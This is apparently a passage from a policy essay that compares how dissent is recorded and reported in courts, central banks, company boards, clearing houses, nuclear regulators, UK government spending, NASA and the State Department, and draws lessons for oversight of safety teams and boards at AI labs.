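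### A dissent addressed to Congress

Dissenters sometimes write for legislators instead of future courts. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tyre plant in Alabama, sued the company for paying her less than men in the same job. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled against her by 5 to 4. The majority held that she had missed the law's deadline for complaints, which was 180 days after a discriminatory pay decision. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that employees often don't know what their colleagues earn, and that each unequal pay cheque should count as a new violation. She wrote that "the ball is in Congress' court".

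In January 2009 President Barack Obama signed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which restarts the 180-day filing period with every affected pay cheque. The law adopted the substance of Ginsburg's position, but that does not establish that her dissent caused it.

The timing suggests that Ginsburg's dissent played a more modest role. The House of Representatives passed a bill about two months after the ruling, but its supporters couldn't get it through the Senate in 2008, and the White House had threatened a veto. The bill passed after an election enlarged the Democratic majority and brought in a president who supported it. The dissent hadn't changed, so it can't explain why the bill failed in 2008 and succeeded the next year.

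The dissent probably also helped by identifying the rule that Congress would have to change and giving campaigners an authoritative argument for changing it. But Congress might have found the remedy anyway, since it had overturned several of the court's rulings on employment discrimination in 1991. Ledbetter's case is famous because Congress acted, so to estimate how often such appeals work, researchers would also have to count the dissents that legislators ignored.

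### Votes at the Bank of England

Central bankers answer nearly the same question at every meeting, so their disagreements are easier to measure. Since 1997 the Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee has set the main UK interest rate by majority vote, and the Bank publishes how each member voted.

An outsider can turn a split vote into a number by averaging the rates members voted for and subtracting the rate the committee set. Economists call the result the skew. In June 2007, for instance, five members voted to keep the rate at 5.5%, while four, including the governor, Mervyn King, voted for 5.75%. The average vote was about 5.61%, so the skew was +0.11 percentage points. The committee raised the rate to 5.75% the following month.

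In 2004 the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen examined whether the skew generally predicts what the committee does next. In outline, the test is a regression:

next rate change = a + b × skew + c × change expected by financial markets + error

The market term matters because traders already know much about where rates are heading. If the votes added nothing to what traders know, *b* would be about zero. Gerlach-Kristen found that *b* was positive in the committee's early years, so rates tended to move in the direction the minority had wanted, even after allowing for market expectations. Economists later found the same pattern at the central banks of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Sweden.

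This is good evidence that published votes help outsiders predict a committee's decisions, but weaker evidence that the dissenters understood the economy better than their colleagues. The same people usually vote again at the next meeting, and after a 5–4 split only one of them has to change sides for the minority to win. Central banks also tend to move rates in a series of small steps, so the minority may only want the next step a little sooner. To find out who was right, researchers would have to compare each member's preferred rate with what later happened to inflation and employment. An AI regulator would need evidence of who was right, because it wants to know whether a model is dangerous as well as what the lab will do next.

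Because the skew is an average, it can also hide disagreement. In August 2008 one member voted to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, another voted to cut it by the same amount, and the other seven voted for no change. The skew was zero, as it would have been after a unanimous vote. Two months later, as the financial crisis deepened, the committee cut the rate by half a point.

The number of dissents also doesn't measure how uncertain members are. In *Uncertainty and voting in monetary policy committees*, Firrell and Reinold (2021) found that disagreement and dissenting votes at the Bank changed little when uncertainty was high. In the model they use, members combine their own reading of the economy with their colleagues' and give more weight to whichever seems more informative. Those weights shift as the economy becomes harder to read, so greater uncertainty needn't increase disagreement.

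*Decade of dissent*, which covers the committee's first ten years, found that some members were persistently more inclined to dissent than others, for reasons the study's other variables didn't capture. A member's career background had almost no effect on dissent, while forecast inflation had a marked effect. The Bank publishes dissenters' names, so outsiders can allow for each member's tendency to dissent.

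### What a safety team lacks

Dissents in courts and central banks are informative partly because of the conditions under which judges and central bankers write them. A typical safety team at an AI lab lacks most of these conditions.

| Condition | US appeals court | Bank of England committee | AI lab safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | Should this ruling stand? | What should the interest rate be? | Changes with the model, the tests and the proposed safeguards |
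| Equal members | One vote each | One vote each | Members may report to one another, and executives decide |
| Secure tenure | For life | Fixed terms | The company can dismiss members and controls their pay |
| Written reasons | Published opinions | Published minutes | Depends on the company |
| Known next reviewer | The Supreme Court, if it agrees to hear the case | The same committee, at its next meeting | Often nobody outside the company |

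Without a fixed question, an outsider can't calculate anything like the skew. One member of a safety team may want a week's delay, another stronger safeguards, and a third no release ever, and these positions have no meaningful average. The next decision will also concern a different model, so a close vote on one release is a poor guide to the vote on the next.

Votes are harder to interpret when the voters differ in rank. Mervyn King was outvoted in June 2007 although he chaired the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which suggests that his colleagues didn't feel obliged to follow him, but members of a safety team at an AI lab may well feel obliged to follow their manager.

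AI lab employees lack the secure tenure of judges, so their silence is less reassuring. If judges with jobs for life hold back dissents to avoid extra work and bad feeling, employees who could lose their salary and shares probably hold back more. Publishing their names could add to the pressure to stay silent, as the prospect of published transcripts did at the Federal Reserve.

The biggest difference between appeals courts and AI labs is probably that a lab's safety team has no outside reviewer above it, and no losing side to bring a dissent to one. When an appeals judge dissents, the losing side has a strong interest in taking that dissent to the Supreme Court, and the judge need do nothing more. The people who would bear the risk of an AI release usually don't know that the safety team has met, let alone that one of its members objected. An employee who wants an outsider to review the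 decision therefore has to deliver the objection personally, and the company may treat that as a leak.

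## Minority statements and resignations on company boards

If a director of a listed US company resigns over a disagreement, the company must report the dispute publicly within days. The rule doesn't cover a lab's safety staff or directors who stay on the board, and very few departures produce such a report.

Outsiders seldom learn how sitting directors voted. Boards also rarely split, partly because the chair can keep a contested proposal off the agenda until the objectors agree. Directors also have to keep working together. Eckstein and Granov (2024) argue in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* that friendship and shared background make directors reluctant to expose colleagues to lawsuits and bad press. In Israel, directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 2% of board meetings, according to research cited by Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) in *Reputation Concerns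 of Independent Directors*.

Minutes usually record who attended, which papers the directors received and what they decided. They may cover the discussion in a single sentence, because company lawyers know a court could read them later. A director who votes no can ask for the minutes to show it, and sometimes has a legal reason to. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, directors who approve an unlawful dividend can be personally liable, but a director who dissented can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes. A minority statement also gives the director's reasons, like a judge's dissenting opinion. US companies don't have to publish minutes or minority statements.

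Resignation letters vary more in how specific they are. When Steven Shulman left the board of Walgreens in 2022, he wrote that the company had refused to classify him as independent and that this had kept him out of several board meetings. Dominique Mielle, who left the board of the Californian utility PG&E in 2020, objected to how it was carrying out the state governor's plan for the company and to its decision to keep a particular consulting firm. A regulator could follow up either complaint. When four directors left Bio-Rad Laboratories in 2017, the company cited only disagreements about "executive personnel and corporate governance matters", which gave a regulator little to follow up.

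### What a company must report when a director leaves

Listed companies report important events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, which anyone can read. Item 5.02(a) of the form covers directors who resign, or refuse to stand for re-election, because of a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. The steps are:

1. The director tells the company of the decision to leave. This notice starts the clock, even if the director will stay for some weeks. At least one executive officer must know about the disagreement for Item 5.02(a) to apply.
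2. Within four business days, the company files the form. It gives the date, the director's committee seats and a brief description of the circumstances that it believes caused the departure. If the director has written to the company about the reasons, it must attach the letter.
3. No later than the day of filing, the company gives the director a copy and the chance to reply, saying whether the account is right and, if not, what is wrong with it.
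4. The company files any reply within two business days of receiving it.

Without such a disagreement, the company has to report only the departure and its date. It does not have to file anything when a director is outvoted but stays on the board.

The deadline can leave the departing person little time. In *Exhibit 17*, a letter attached to a filing by Zivo, the writer objected to having only a few hours to review the draft and consult a lawyer. The writer also disputed the company's account, saying Zivo had announced a dismissal before anyone asked for a resignation. Because Zivo had to file the letter, investors could compare the two accounts.

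SEC staff check the dates of director resignations, but the reasons are much harder to check. *Director Resignations* (2025) describes how staff questioned whether Klotho Neurosciences had filed on time, because its report of 30 August 2024 gave 25 August as the date of a director's resignation. The company's right to use a shorter form for selling new shares depended on filing on time.

In 2006 Thomas Perkins resigned from the board of Hewlett-Packard because he objected to its decision to ask another director to leave after an investigation into leaks. The company reported his resignation without mentioning a disagreement. The SEC ordered it not to break the disclosure rule again but imposed no fine. SEC staff later confirmed in guidance that a dispute over how a board handles a colleague's alleged misconduct counts as a disagreement about the company's policies or practices.

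### The stricter rule for auditors

A company's outside auditor has a role a little like that of an outside evaluator at an AI lab. When an auditor resigns, declines reappointment or is dismissed, the company must file a Form 8-K under Item 4.01 within four business days. *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide from the law firm Cooley, warns that the company can't wait until its annual report to disclose the change.

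Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, the company must say in the filing whether the auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also describe any disagreement about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if the two sides had not settled it. The rule covers the last two financial years and the months since.

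The auditor can then correct the company's account. The company must give the auditor a copy by the day it files and ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees. The company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it, and is supposed to get it in time to file within ten business days of the original report.

A company has to report a director's disagreement only if it believes the disagreement caused the director to leave, so someone has to judge the director's motive. When a company changes auditors, it has to report any serious disagreement with the old one, even if the disagreement was resolved or didn't cause the change. It also has to ask the auditor for a reply, whereas a director who wants to avoid a fight can choose not to send one. A filing that mentions no disagreement should therefore be more reassuring when an auditor leaves than when a director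 does.

### Leaving "for personal reasons"

Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K filings by S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. Of the 3,825 filings about departing directors and senior executives, four disclosed a disagreement, or about 0.1%. That share understates how often directors leave in open protest, because the total includes executives, whose reasons companies don't have to give. An earlier study of independent directors (those without a management job or other close ties to the company) found disagreements in about 1.6% of cases between 2004 and 2012.

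The four filings covered 12 directors, ten of whom resigned in two groups. Even these filings contained little news. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the departure of six directors from the pipeline company Williams a day before the company did, and investors in PG&E had known for weeks that most of its board would leave.

A director who wants to leave quietly can cite personal reasons or other commitments, and the company can then report only the date. Neither has to tell an outright lie, because the disclosure rule depends on what executives know and what the company believes. SEC staff say a company need not file a Form 8-K when it decides not to nominate a director for another term, unless the director then resigns.

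The investor Peter Thiel's exit from Meta's board in 2022 shows how hard it is to tell evasion from an ordinary departure. Meta said he would not stand for re-election and mentioned no dispute. Later news reports said he had challenged Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, over the company's spending on virtual worlds. Eckstein and Granov treat this as a disagreement that Meta should have disclosed. But other reports said he left to support political candidates, and a director can disagree with a policy for years without leaving because of it.

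Directors have several reasons to prefer a quiet exit. Other companies may see someone who resigned in protest as a troublemaker. Shares made up about 63% of directors' pay in a 2023 survey of mid-sized US companies, so a public row can cost a departing director money. Resigning can also carry a legal risk. In 2013 a Delaware judge let shareholders pursue a claim against three independent directors of Puda Coal, who had resigned after discovering that the chairman had apparently taken most of the company's assets. The judge was concerned that they had left the company in the hands of someone they believed had betrayed it. The ruling didn't find them liable, but it gave other directors a reason to consult a lawyer before resigning in protest.

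When companies rarely report directors' disagreements, an outsider can infer very little from a filing that mentions none. Suppose one departing director in ten leaves over a serious disagreement, and companies report a disagreement in 0.1% of all departures. If a filing mentions no disagreement, the chance that the director left over one falls from 10% to 9.9%. If companies report disagreements in 1.6% of departures, it falls to about 8.5%.

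### Unexpected departures as a warning

An outsider can learn more from whether a director's departure was predictable than from the stated reason for it. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, tried this approach with US companies. In a 2015 version of the paper, they describe 7,154 departures of independent directors from 2,282 firms between 1999 and 2010. They estimated each director's chance of staying another year from facts such as age, attendance, outside jobs and the company's performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75%, and about 30% of departures met this test.

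| Event in the following 12 months | Average frequency | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price has an extreme monthly fall | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a badly received takeover | 18.8% | 3.1 points |

Trouble did not become more likely after expected departures. So quiet resignations carry only a little information. The last row implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise a 5% chance of a serious problem to about 6%. The reviewer's objection in the earlier example had a ratio of 4, which raised the same 5% chance to 17%.

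Fahlenbrach and colleagues also asked whether directors leave because they see trouble coming, or whether trouble follows because the board has lost a good monitor. They used directors' deaths to separate the two, since directors who die have not chosen to leave. Bad events were not significantly more common after deaths, which suggests that the directors who resigned had seen trouble coming. The test is rather weak, though, because the sample had only 124 deaths. About 23 of them would have preceded a bad event by chance, and a three-percentage-point increase would have added only about four more.

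Studies of open disputes have fewer cases. *Boardroom brawls* (Agrawal and Chen, 2017) examined 181 resignations amid disputes at 80 small firms, according to Fahlenbrach and colleagues. That is an average of more than two per firm, so protesters may often leave together, as they did at Williams and Bio-Rad. A group is harder to dismiss as one person with a grievance. But a sample of open disputes doesn't show how many directors left quietly over similar disagreements. Older samples are especially selective because, until August 2004, companies had to disclose a director's disagreement only if the director asked them to.

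Reluctance to protest also varies with a director's career. *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010), Dewally and Peck's study of 52 public resignations, found that younger directors with active careers were more likely to go public, while those who left "quietly" tended to be retirees in their mid-sixties. An overseer who waits for a public protest may therefore hear least from boards full of retired executives.

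### Published votes in China

In China, directors can make a disagreement public without resigning. Since 2004, listed companies have had to publish their independent directors' votes whenever one of them dissents, along with the dissenter's name and opinion and the subject of the proposal. Jiang and colleagues gathered every case up to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained, and found 859 such proposals at 609 meetings. The most common subjects were investments and takeovers, followed by deals with related parties, such as a company controlled by the main shareholder.

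Even though dissent had to be published, it occurred in only about 0.6% of board meetings. Of the 859 proposals that drew dissent, 92% passed anyway and 597 had only one dissenter. Share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% relative to the market around the announcement of a dissent, and banks afterwards lent less to those companies.

The study also provides unusually direct evidence on whether regulators act after a dissent. In June 2004, three independent directors of the company Ha Ci objected to deals with its controlling shareholders. China's securities regulator immediately opened an investigation, citing the dissent, and penalised the company and its chairman. According to Jiang and colleagues, a dissent almost always led to an investigation. In the year after a dissent, a company's chance of being sanctioned by the regulator or a stock exchange rose by about 11 percentage points relative to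 similar companies without one. The average chance was 7%.

Some of that increase probably comes from the extra scrutiny, because close investigation of any company may turn up a violation. Some directors may also have dissented because they expected the regulator to investigate. With FDA reviewers, the bias seemed to be in the opposite direction, because their doubts led to earlier warnings. Later trouble can therefore overstate or understate how often dissenters were right, depending on how the overseer responds to dissent.

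About 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. First-term directors, who needed management's support to get a second term, dissented less than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal. But dissenters gained slightly more seats on other boards over the next three years, about 0.15 each. This benefit is uncertain, because *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?* found that vigilant Chinese directors lost more seats and saw no long-run benefit.

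Protection from the regulator may have mattered more. When the regulator punished a company, about 44% of its independent directors received a personal penalty, and having dissented cut that chance to about 31%. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that directors voted against management more often after seeing someone in their network of boards penalised for negligence. Fear of a regulator can offset fear of management, but it also encourages some directors to object mainly to protect themselves.

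### Boards of AI labs

A private AI lab doesn't file Form 8-K, so if a director resigns over the release of a model, the company can keep the reason confidential unless the director or a colleague speaks out. The company also has no public share price that could fall in response. Investors may hear about the dispute but have little reason to tell a regulator.

A lab that lists its shares must report later departures under Item 5.02. Its prospectus must cover recent disagreements with auditors under Item 304, but the standard form has no matching item for directors who resigned in protest before the listing. Insiders may be especially unlikely to make disputes public in the months after a listing, because they usually agree not to sell their shares during that time and would lose money if a dispute lowered the price.

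If a director of a listed lab resigned because it had released a model with weak safeguards, this would almost certainly count as a disagreement over the lab's operations, policies or practices. A head of safety who quit for the same reason would usually not trigger a filing, because Form 8-K covers only directors and a few top officers. Even if the head of safety were one of those officers, the company would not have to give the reason. Item 304 concerns accounts, so it wouldn't cover a dispute over safety tests. Where a lab is part of a larger listed company, as Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Item 5.02(a) covers the parent's directors, who may know little about any one model.

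Control by a nonprofit or a trust creates another gap in disclosure. A listed company has to report when someone leaves its own board. The directors of a nonprofit that controls it, or the trustees who choose its directors, could resign in protest without a filing unless they also sat on the company's board. They may be more willing to protest, since many hold no shares in the business and owe their duty to a mission. They can also do more than resign. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

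Who appoints the directors probably matters more than the legal form. In China, dissent was rarer at companies whose largest shareholder owned a bigger stake, perhaps because that shareholder had more say over who joined the board. A board's silence should reassure an overseer less when the founder controls the lab than when someone else appoints the directors.

The statistical results are harder to transfer to AI labs. About 7.5% of the independent directors in Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample left each year. At that rate, five labs with ten such directors each would have about four departures a year, perhaps one of them a surprise. A regulator could not learn much from so few cases, especially when the likelihood ratio is near 1.2. The ratio is also based on faulty accounts, lawsuits and falling share prices, which directors are fairly well placed to foresee. They may be much worse at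 judging whether a model's safeguards will hold, especially if management has filtered the information they receive.

Eckstein and Granov propose that the SEC interview some departing directors and compare their answers with what the companies filed. A regulator responsible for five AI labs could interview every director who left, because there are so few departures.

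## Rules that send overruled advice to an overseer

In a few fields, an organisation must tell its overseer when it goes against the advice of its own experts, so the overseer can learn of the disagreement without anyone resigning. Such a rule is a reporting trigger, meaning a defined event obliges somebody to send a report. The adviser only has to give the advice. In other fields, an employee who disagrees has to start a procedure personally, and the result may never leave the organisation.

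Three reporting triggers, two from Europe's financial and nuclear industries and one from British government, work as follows.

| | EU clearing houses | British nuclear sites | UK government spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The board decides not to follow its risk committee's advice | The operator intends to reject its safety committee's advice, even in part | A minister orders spending that the department's top official says falls short of official standards |
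| Sender | The clearing house | The operator | The official |
| Recipient | EU and national regulators, and the committee | The nuclear regulator | Two parliamentary committees, the head of the spending auditor and the Treasury |
| Deadline | Promptly | As soon as practicable | Promptly |
| Publicity | None required | None required | Published online unless confidential |

### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a financial trade and bears the loss if one of them can't pay. Because its failure could spread losses across a market, the EU's regulation on clearing houses, EMIR, requires each one to have a risk committee. *Article 28 Risk committee*, published by ESMA, the EU's financial markets authority, gives the current text. The committee includes independent directors and representatives of both the firms that use the clearing house and those firms'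 clients. An independent director chairs it, and no group may have a majority. The committee advises on significant changes to how the clearing house manages risk, such as a new risk model or a new type of product, but not on daily operations.

Under Article 28(5), a clearing house that reports rejecting the committee's advice must also explain why. The original 2012 version required only a notice to the national regulator. A regulator can use a notice alone to decide where to look, but with an explanation it can also test the clearing house's reasons.

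Article 28(5) also covers disputes about whether the board followed the advice. Suppose the committee recommends that clients post 10% more collateral and the board approves 4% more. The board might consider this close enough and report nothing. Committee members have a duty of confidentiality, but any one of them may tell the national regulator that the clearing house hasn't followed the committee's advice.

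Disagreement within the committee doesn't trigger a report. If the committee supports a risky product by six votes to five and the board agrees, the clearing house doesn't have to report the split. The regulators could still learn of it, because they can ask to attend meetings without voting and to receive information about the committee's activities.

There seems to be no public count of how often clearing houses send these notices. A low number could mean either that boards respect their committees or that the committees recommend only what the board will accept.

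### Nuclear sites

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to the licences of British nuclear sites. Condition 13 requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee with at least seven members, including one or more who are independent of the operator. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference and can have a member removed.

A clearing house reports a decision its board has already made, but a nuclear operator must report earlier, when it intends to reject advice, and must give its reasons. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can therefore ask questions before the operator acts.

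The operator must also send ONR a full record of every committee meeting within 14 days, whether or not it has rejected any advice. An inspector can then check the minutes for serious recommendations that the operator neither followed nor reported rejecting.

ONR's guidance of March 2026 counts a recommendation as advice only if ignoring it could significantly harm nuclear safety or lead to a breach of the licence. An operator can reject the committee's other points without notifying anyone. This spares ONR trivial notices, but it gives operators a reason to argue that an awkward recommendation was only a point for consideration. The minutes are again a safeguard, since they should include the other points. The guidance also tells inspectors to look for a formal record of differences of professional opinion, so ONR may learn about minority views that operators don't have to report.

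ONR's guidance warns that requiring these committees to agree to or endorse proposals could undermine their advisory role. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the company's safety group. A committee with a veto can stop a dangerous decision, but it also shares responsibility for the decisions it allows, which gives it a reason to defend them later.

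Operators can seek urgent advice outside a full committee meeting, under arrangements that ONR has approved. The guidance allows this only for genuine safety emergencies, not for commercial convenience. The full committee must then consider the matter as soon as possible. Without these limits, an operator could avoid the committee by calling every difficult decision urgent.

Operators should summarise the committee's advice, and what they did about it, in an annual site review. As with clearing houses, there seems to be no public count of rejections, so outsiders can't easily tell how well the condition works.

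### How a ministerial direction works

The UK government's rule has a much longer public record. A department's top civil servant, the permanent secretary, is normally also its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The 2025 edition of HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards for that spending: it must be lawful and within budget (regularity), meet Parliament's expectations of public conduct (propriety), be good value for money, and be feasible.

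If a minister's proposal falls short, the procedure is:

1. The accounting officer raises the problem with the minister and considers whether changing the proposal would solve it.
2. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the officer must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and specify which standard the proposal fails.
3. Once the minister gives the direction, the officer carries it out.
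4. The officer promptly sends the request, the direction and any relevant papers to the overseers. These are the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee, the committee that covers the department, the Treasury and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office.
5. The officer publishes the request and the direction. If the public interest requires secrecy, the overseers still get the papers, along with an estimate of when publication will be possible.

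Responsibility for the spending then passes from the official to the minister. This gives the official a personal reason, which most dissenters lack, to ask for a direction. But a direction can't make unlawful spending lawful. In 1991 Tim Lankester, who ran Britain's overseas aid department, asked for one before paying towards the Pergau dam in Malaysia, which he considered a bad use of aid. The High Court ruled in 1994 that the payment was unlawful.

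### What happened to the directions

The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) counted 62 ministerial directions between 1990 and 2015, fewer than three a year. Of these, 77% were made on value-for-money grounds. None concerned feasibility, which the Treasury added as a ground only in 2011.

The early figures may be too low. The government's count in Hansard (2000), the official record of Parliament, ranges from none to five directions a year between 1990 and mid-2000. But the prime minister said in a statement in Hansard (1999) that, until December 1994, departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity. He also said that nobody kept a central record of officials' formal notes of dissent unless they led to a direction.

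Ministerial directions have been published by default since 2011, although the government's online collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has none from 2011 to 2014. An undated Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business, put the number published since April 2011 at 41. The annual number rose during the pandemic, from seven in 2018 and five in 2019 to 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*.

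When a department reports a direction, the National Audit Office tells the Public Accounts Committee, which can investigate. The committee investigated after a direction about Kids Company, a charity for young people. In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's accounting officer advised that a £3 million grant to the charity was unlikely to be good value, and a minister ordered the payment. The charity closed shortly afterwards.

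The official had been right, but the warning came very late. Kids Company had already received government grants for 15 years, and the total reached £42 million from seven departments. Officials had worried about its finances for well over a decade. Two months before the direction, the same accounting officer had considered asking for one over a £4.3 million payment but decided against it. The Public Accounts Committee used the direction to expose the lack of earlier ones, and concluded that accounting officers across government had failed to stand up to ministers.

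Some far more expensive failures never led to a direction. One was an £11.4 billion programme to modernise the health service's computer systems, which the government broke up in 2011. Another was FiReControl, a plan to replace local fire control rooms with regional centres, which wasted at least £469 million. About half of all directions concerned less than £20 million. Only two since 1990 had exceeded £2.6 billion, the average value of a project in the government's major projects portfolio.

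An overseer who relied on directions to find the worst spending decisions would therefore have missed many. The National Audit Office blamed the incentives, because accounting officers depend on a good relationship with their minister and see confrontation as bad for their careers. Robin Butler, who led the civil service from 1988 to 1998, said that asking for a direction was "almost like the nuclear weapon". Those incentives change when officials expect a new government. Civil Service World describes an "avalanche" of directions in late 2009 and early 2010, when officials wanted protection from the next government's questions. Labour ministers were also asking them to fund an economic stimulus, so self-protection explains only part of the increase.

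The threat of a direction may also have stopped some bad proposals early. The National Audit Office accepted this was plausible, but the Treasury kept no record of cases where officials raised concerns without requesting a direction. The same problem arose with FDA reviewers and appeals judges, whose objections can leave less evidence when they succeed.

### When a direction isn't dissent

Officials sometimes ask for a direction even when they agree with the minister. When the government took control of British Steel's blast furnaces in April 2025 to prevent a shutdown, the permanent secretary supported the decision but couldn't give assurances about its value for money or feasibility (Markson 2025, *British Steel*). HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* includes guidance on using directions so that urgent spending can go ahead before Parliament authorises it.

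Such formalities weaken the signal. Suppose officials request a direction for 10% of poor-value schemes and 1% of sound ones, so that a request is 10 times as likely for a poor-value scheme. If a crisis leads them to request one for a further 10% of each kind, the rates become 20% and 11%, and a request is only about 1.8 times as likely for a poor-value scheme. An overseer can recover most of the lost information by reading the request, which has to specify the standard at issue. But reading requests takes time, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that each direction risked "getting lost in the noise" during the pandemic.

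Delays and secrecy also limit what the public can learn. The Institute for Government found that some directions had stayed unpublished for many months. In March 2026 a Treasury minister declined to say whether any confidential directions had been issued since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026). The parliamentary committees should still have received any unpublished directions, so this affects public knowledge more than oversight.

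Officials can also avoid a direction by deciding that a doubtful proposal just about meets the standards. Ferry, Murphie and Midgley, accounting academics who gave evidence to MPs in 2023, say this happened with the Towns Fund, which gave grants to English towns. Ministers chose some towns that had scored lower than others they left out. Civil servants considered the standards met because ministers had "provided a rationale", but the Public Accounts Committee found the justifications vague.

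Scotland's rule for telling auditors about overruled advice works only if the decision to overrule is put in writing, which has not always happened. The Scottish Government's *Memorandum to Accountable Officers* requires officials to get written authority before taking an action that conflicts with their duties, to copy it to Parliament's auditors and to publish it, usually within a month. Holyrood's *Ministerial directions come into sharper focus thanks to the Scottish ferry fiasco* reports that the auditors criticised the lack of documented directions on two controversial ferry contracts.

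One remedy is to make officials report on every major project, not just the ones they object to. The Treasury now requires a written assessment against the four standards at set stages of each major project, and a published summary. An official with doubts must then either express them or sign a statement that conceals them, and signing such a statement is harder than saying nothing. But Ferry and colleagues note that departments often failed to publish the summaries as intended, and that the summaries had too little detail for readers to understand the decision.

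Ferry and colleagues also argue that the cause of a direction should be "clear and obvious and not a matter of opinion", so that unelected officials can't use directions to obstruct policies they merely dislike. That standard seems to rule out most technical disputes about safety, which are matters of opinion. The clearing-house and nuclear rules suggest a way around this problem, since whether the organisation rejected the committee's advice is usually a matter of fact, even though the advice itself may be a matter of opinion.

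### Dissent procedures at the NRC and NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA have more elaborate procedures for technical disagreement than most employers. Both rely on staff to start the process, and neither agency automatically sends an objection to an outside overseer.

NRC staff can formally disagree in two ways. Before the agency completes a document, an employee involved in it can refuse to agree and explain why in writing, which is called a non-concurrence. Managers have to respond in writing, and the person who signs the document sees both sides. Once the agency has made a decision, an employee can file a differing professional opinion, which goes to the three-person panel described earlier. The employee can ask the agency to publish the file when the case is over.

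Michael Peck, a former NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion in 2013. He argued that the plant's owner hadn't shown that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby, and that the plant should stop operating until it did. The agency's review panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal. The public first heard of his objection in August 2014, more than a year after he filed it, when the Associated Press reported it from a leak. The NRC published the case file that September, which let outside engineers compare Peck's argument with the panel's reply.

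These procedures are more encouraging than reviews of how NRC staff see them. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals, some employees who had raised differing views believed that managers had punished them for it. They may have been mistaken, since an employee can get a poor appraisal for other reasons. Their beliefs still matter to an overseer, because employees deciding whether to object will be guided by what seems to have happened to others who did.

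NASA developed its formal dissent process after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The investigators blamed both the foam and NASA's culture, including barriers that kept engineers' concerns from reaching decision-makers.

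Under NASA's process, someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint memo that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. They take it to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's head. A reader of the memo can see at once whether the two sides disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

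The 2024 flight of Boeing's *Starliner* capsule tested NASA's handling of disagreement. Several thrusters failed as the capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA and Boeing engineers argued for weeks about whether it could bring them home safely. In August NASA decided to return it empty, although Boeing considered it safe for the crew. The capsule landed without trouble, but that doesn't show the cautious engineers were wrong, because a return with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster would usually go well.

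In its investigation report, published in February 2026, NASA put the flight in its most serious class of mishap and criticised leadership and culture as well as the hardware. Some staff described heated meetings and concerns that leaders had dismissed. NASA had already had a formal dissent process for years. A written procedure is therefore weak evidence that people feel able to use it, even at an organisation that created it after a fatal accident.

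### The Kabul cable

The State Department keeps Dissent Channel messages within a small circle of officials, as the channel's rules require. In 2023 a congressional committee demanded to see one of the messages.

On 13 July 2021, about two dozen diplomats at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation. The Taliban took the city on 15 August. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the message four days later, and in March 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Michael McCaul, subpoenaed it.

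Secretary of State Antony Blinken refused to hand it over, arguing that diplomats write frankly because they expect only senior officials to read their messages. If Congress could obtain one message, later authors would have to assume that politicians might read theirs and use them against the administration or the authors themselves. Some would soften their objections and others wouldn't write at all, so the secretary would lose the warnings the channel exists to provide. The Federal Reserve's experience with transcripts suggests that this chilling effect can be real.

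McCaul replied that the committee wanted the warning, not the authors' names, which the department could black out. Congress had a duty to find out what officials knew before the evacuation, during which a bombing killed 13 American service members. A summary from the department couldn't settle that, because the department had an interest in how the message read. The argument that disclosure would chill dissent would also apply to every message, including those that showed serious mistakes, so accepting it in full would put the whole channel beyond oversight.

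Both sides had a good point, and they settled on limited access. The department first offered a briefing and a summary, which McCaul rejected. In May 2023, as the committee prepared to hold Blinken in contempt, the department let McCaul and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, read the message and the department's response at its offices, with the names removed. It later extended the offer to the rest of the committee. Members could read the documents but not keep or publish them.

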